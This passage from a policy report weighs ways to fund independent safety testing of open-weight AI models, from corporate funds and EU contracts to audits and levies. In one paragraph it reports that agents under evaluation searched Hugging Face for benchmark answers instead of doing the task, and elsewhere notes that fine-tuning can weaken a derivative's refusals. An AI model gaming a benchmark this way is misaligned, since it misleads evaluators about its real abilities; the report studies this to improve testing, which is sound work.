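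These companies also want to avoid new restrictions. In the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories oppose "sweeping restrictions" on distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. Independent tests could help the companies argue that a particular open model is safe enough to publish. But the signatories ask lawmakers to fund shared evaluation frameworks, which suggests that they would rather have taxpayers pay.

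NVIDIA has also started an alliance with about 70 partners to build and share open models and tools for cyber defence, according to SmarterX. If 70 companies split the €6.7 million evenly, each would pay about €96,000 a year, which is close to the average share in the CII.

Companies that sell closed models might also agree to contribute, even though they would be paying to test their rivals' products. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all given money to secure open-source software, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing rivals' models would also reduce the disadvantage of companies that already pay to test their own.

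That motive also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic might gain customers if the tests made open models look dangerous, while NVIDIA would gain if they made them look safe. A fund with both kinds of company as members would be more credible than a fund with only one kind, as long as no member could choose the testers or hold back a report.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a fund with rules of this kind. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is $9.5 million a year for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none became too close to one developer. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would also reduce the risk of competitors breaking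 antitrust law by pooling their money.

At that rate, the smallest of these contributions would cover the whole €6.7 million. But the plan is mainly for testing the contributors' own models, and they may be less willing to pay for tests of DeepSeek's. They also wouldn't be obliged to keep paying. The CII's members could stop after three years, but testing would have to continue for as long as developers release models.

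### A membership body with shared tests and a badge

A body like OpenSSF could cost much less, because it would maintain tests for others to run. The AI Evaluator Forum could host this work. Eight research organisations, including METR and RAND, founded it in December 2025 to coordinate on shared standards, and all eight are in the United States or Britain.

Sharing test results saves money because people often pay for the same evaluation several times. According to Hugging Face, a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same benchmark on the same model because earlier testers published only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, has created a common format for full results so that other teams can build on them. Shared software also saves labour. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could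 take a week before they built their system, and takes hours with it.

The same project shows how easily routine testing stops. By April 2026 the team had paused evaluations of new models to study how reliable its results were. This was sensible for researchers, but users of models released in the meantime had to find evaluations elsewhere.

A testing body funded by members' dues couldn't make all its tests public, because agents could look up the answers. Kapoor and colleagues inspected their records and found agents searching Hugging Face for a benchmark's answers instead of doing the task. The dues would have to pay someone to write private questions and replace any that leaked.

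A badge could work better for models than it did for software. Projects certified themselves for the CII's badge, but outsiders can download a model, run the standard tests and publish the results without the developer's permission. For example, when Z.ai left hacking tests out of its GLM-5.2 release, an independent tester could have run them and added the results to the badge. Each badge should expire after about a year and apply only to one exact set of weights, so that the maker of a derivative can't advertise the original model's results after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

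Dues could probably cover the estimated €1 million for upkeep. They are unlikely to cover expert testing of 28 model families a year, because non-members could read the results for free.

### Deep tests of a few models and automated tests of many

Alpha-Omega's division of labour suits open-weight models well. If the year's eight most important new model families each got €250,000 of expert testing, and the other 20 each got €50,000 of mostly automated testing, the total would be €3 million. Spending €150,000 on each of the 28 would cost €4.2 million.

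Automated tests can be very cheap when each question has a single written answer. Hugging Face cites a method that replaced 14,000 questions with 100 and changed the result by about 2%. Savings on tests of agents are much smaller, because each task takes many steps. The best general method Hugging Face found cuts the cost of agent tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

These shortcuts preserve the ranking of models but can miss dangerous faults. A hundred questions can show that a derivative has stopped refusing harmful requests altogether, but they will almost never reveal a fault that appears once in 10,000 prompts. The automated tests are therefore most useful for deciding, together with download figures, which models need expert testing. A widely used model that doesn't lead in any area would then be more likely to get a full test than it is with CAISI or AISI.

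Like Alpha-Omega's engineers, a testing team could get to know one developer's models over several releases and learn where earlier versions had failed. It would need to remain separate from the developer. The rotation that Koivula and Tlaie suggest would help with this, but some of the team's knowledge would be lost.

The $12.5 million that AI and cloud companies gave for open-source security in March 2026 would pay for nearly two years of the estimated testing programme. But those companies gave partly to deal with the many reports their own tools were generating, and they have less reason to pay for tests of other companies' models. Several of them also publish open-weight models, so they would be funding tests of their own products and should have no say in which models the testers choose.

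### Public contracts

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, already pays outsiders to assess AI models. Its tender for this work was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A group led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which runs for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026)). If the other parts also run for three years, the EU will spend about €3 million a year.

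The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five cover different risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covers software for testing agents. For each risk, the contractors will

- work out with the AI Office how harm could happen and what level of risk is too high
- build tests that only the Commission can see, and adapt public ones
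- write a standard procedure and a template for reports
- carry out complicated tests on request, such as measuring how much a model helps a person with a dangerous task
- brief the office regularly on new models and new ways to misuse them

Testing on request suits open-weight models especially well. Because the contract is already signed, an official can send a new model to the testers on the day it is released.

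The winners are independent specialists rather than model developers. One of them, SecureBio, had earlier won a CAISI contract for biological threat evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). Governments in both the US and Europe therefore have experience buying this work.

But the EU contracts support enforcement of the AI Act, and the notice includes no commitment to test every widely used open model. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that closed models might face rigorous scrutiny in Europe while equally capable open ones were released with very little. They wanted the AI Office's network of evaluators to develop methods for open weights as well.

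The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published Özcan and colleagues' warning, goes further in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. It wants government safety institutes to commission evaluations from European firms, and complains that Europe spends heavily on computing and training but comparatively little on managing the risks. It doesn't estimate what the evaluations would cost. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) recommends that existing regulators develop open benchmarks for their own sectors, which would mostly help with reliability in fields such as health care.

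There may be legal limits on using open-source maintenance money to test AI models. The German fund pays for software, and so would the EU's planned maintenance instrument. According to the annexes to its open-source strategy, the European Commission will judge that instrument by the share of Europe's critical software dependencies that receive support. The annexes also report that the Commission has allocated €50 million to develop open AI models, but none of the strategy's fourteen indicators counts tests of AI models.

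One way round this is to split the work. The programs that run evaluations are software, so a software fund could plausibly pay to maintain them. Running the evaluations would need money from the AI Office or a safety institute, whose job already includes testing models.

Public money isn't permanent, as Germany's budget delays showed. Governments also have political reasons to scrutinize some countries' models more than others', and CAISI's mandate is an example. A contract would limit both problems while it lasted if it specified in advance which models qualify for testing and gave testers the right to publish their results.

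### Certified versions

OpenSSL earns its money from support and certificates that companies need. A business could similarly have a laboratory test one version of a popular open model, then sell that version with filters, advice and yearly retesting. If it had 70 customers, about as many as OpenSSL had contracts in 2023, a €150,000 evaluation would cost each a little over €2,100.

Open-weight models are in one respect easier to certify than closed ones, because a downloaded file stays the same and a buyer can check that it matches the one the laboratory tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies change the model behind an online service without telling customers, so an earlier test may not cover the current model. An open-weight model's certificate can still go out of date when attackers find new methods.

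The main objection is that buyers pay for certificates only when a rule or a customer requires them. A government rule creates the demand for OpenSSL's certificates, but nobody has to buy a certified language model.

Governments could create demand for testing as customers. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that when two products are equally capable, public buyers should prefer the one with a published safety evaluation. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, so even a mild preference might persuade sellers to pay for tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. Insurers could also ask for a model to be tested before they cover a company that relies on it.

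Sellers shouldn't test their own products, so models would need independent laboratories like those that test cryptography. Certification could work across borders, since a European firm could have a Chinese model certified and then sell it. But customers would mostly pay for tests of reliability and data security, not tests of how a model could be misused.

### Compulsory audits and levies

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

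The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* can apply to open-weight developers. The version that the state Senate passed defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, which developers do when they publish weights. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the law covers any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, including developers based outside the state.

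But the audit applies only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. Z.ai's 2025 revenue would have exempted it, and most makers of derivatives are far too small to need an audit. Only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold by mid-2026, though analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

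Illinois would also struggle to make a foreign company comply. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the state's attorney general would have to go to court to collect it.

Even a developer that qualifies may not get its model tested. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass by following it. The plan has to describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require the auditor to test the model.

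The developer also chooses the auditor. Illinois bans financial ties between the two and payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still want to be rehired the next year. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, paid its auditor $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues.

A draft federal bill has the same weakness, because large developers would hire the verifiers, who would be licensed by the government (DLA Piper, 2026). *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, defends private verifiers on the grounds that adequate tests don't exist yet and somebody must develop them quickly. That is a good reason to hire outside specialists, but the government could hire them itself, as the EU has.

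Under a levy, companies would have to pay for testing, but a public body would pick the models and the testers. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so a legislature could extend that kind of fee to testing. Brundage and colleagues list levies among several ways to pay auditors, and think even a small levy could support many more auditors. They don't recommend a particular method, because there is little evidence on which works best.

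A levy has an advantage over any voluntary fund in paying for misuse tests, because companies must pay it whether or not they think the tests are worth the money.

Foreign developers are the hardest to charge. A government could instead charge the companies that host open models or sell access to them within its borders, and use the money to test models from anywhere. Just Security suggests requiring models, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass safety tests before they can enter the American market. People could still download a failed model from abroad, but large cloud companies would probably stop offering it, so developers who wanted their models on those platforms would have a reason to cooperate.

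### Ranking the models

| Funding model | Who would pay, and why | What they would buy | Independent tester? | Lasting money? | Chinese models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled corporate fund | Chip, cloud and AI companies, to sell more or avoid restrictions | Tests of selected models | Yes, if members can't choose testers | Until pledges end | Yes, if members agree |
| Membership body | Members, to share costs | Common tests and a badge | Mostly | Fairly steady dues | Yes |
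| Alpha-Omega's split | Large technology companies, to protect what they use | Expert tests of a few, automated tests of many | Yes, if donors stay out of selection | Depends on a few donors | Yes |
| Public contract | Taxpayers, for public safety | Tests on request and repeat tests | Yes, with a right to publish | For the contract's term | Yes |
| Certified versions | Business and public buyers, if a rule or customer demands it | Reliability and security tests of one version | Only with a separate laboratory | While demand lasts | Yes, if a seller offers them |
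| Illinois audit | Large developers, because they must | A check that the company follows its plan | Partly, since the developer chooses | Yes, while the law stands | Few at present |
| Testing levy | Developers or hosts, because they must | Whatever the public body orders | Yes | Yes, while the law stands | Yes, if hosts pay |

Public contracts are the best model to start with because they can pay for misuse tests that companies have little reason to fund, and the EU has already signed one. A levy would be a better source of money in the long run, but it needs a new law. A government could start with contracts paid from taxes and switch to a levy later without changing the testers.

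Corporate money comes third. It could start sooner than a levy and would pay for extra tests. Ideally, it would be divided the way Alpha-Omega divides its funding, under the rules that Koivula and Tlaie propose. A pooled fund and a programme like Alpha-Omega would draw on many of the same companies, so there is little point in starting both.

The membership body ranks fourth as a source of money, but its shared tests are worth paying for early because they would make every other option cheaper. Certified versions rank fifth until public buyers or insurers ask for them. The Illinois audit ranks last because it doesn't pay for model tests, although it may reveal that a developer skipped tests it promised to run.

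### A first contract

A first contract could be fairly small, at €2 million a year. That would cover tests of ten new model families at €150,000 each and twenty derivatives at €5,000 each, plus four people to maintain the tests. The EU AI Office or Britain's AISI could sign it for three years and include more than one testing team, so that a second team could check surprising results.

The contract should state which models qualify, for instance by downloads and scores on automated tests, so that officials can't quietly skip an awkward one. Testing should start as soon as a model is available online, even if its weights aren't out yet. Axios reports that some testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. The team should therefore publish a short first result quickly, and a full report after fine-tuning copies of the model to be harmful. It should repeat the tests every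 year while the model remains popular, and it shouldn't need the developer's permission to publish. It should share dangerous details only with people who can use them for defence.

Every report should also say how rare a fault the tests could have detected. Suppose a buyer wants to distinguish a model that never gives a certain dangerous answer from one that gives it with probability *p* on each prompt. The first always passes *n* tests, and the second passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the safe model by

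```
1 / (1 − p)^n
```

If a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a test, the odds that it lacks a fault that appears once in 100 prompts rise about 23,000-fold, which is excellent evidence. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 prompts, the odds rise by only about 10%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that for any test of this kind there is a fault rate below which no affordable number of prompts gives convincing evidence of safety. Testers therefore can't fulfill a contract to determine simply whether a model is "safe". For rarer faults, the contract should pay for people or programs that actively search for failures.

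The number of faults found would be as poor a measure of success as OpenSSL's vulnerability count. The buyer could instead measure:

- the share of qualifying models tested, and the number of days from release to the first result
- the share of older models retested on time
- how often a second team reaches the same conclusion
- how often hosts, buyers or developers change a decision because of a report

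The buyer should also check the testers' accuracy. It could send them copies of a model, some secretly weakened and some unchanged, and see whether they can tell which are which. Kaur finds that a test's value depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones, rather than on how often an attack succeeds. A team that flagged every copy would catch all the weakened ones, but its reports would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish those copies from the unchanged ones.
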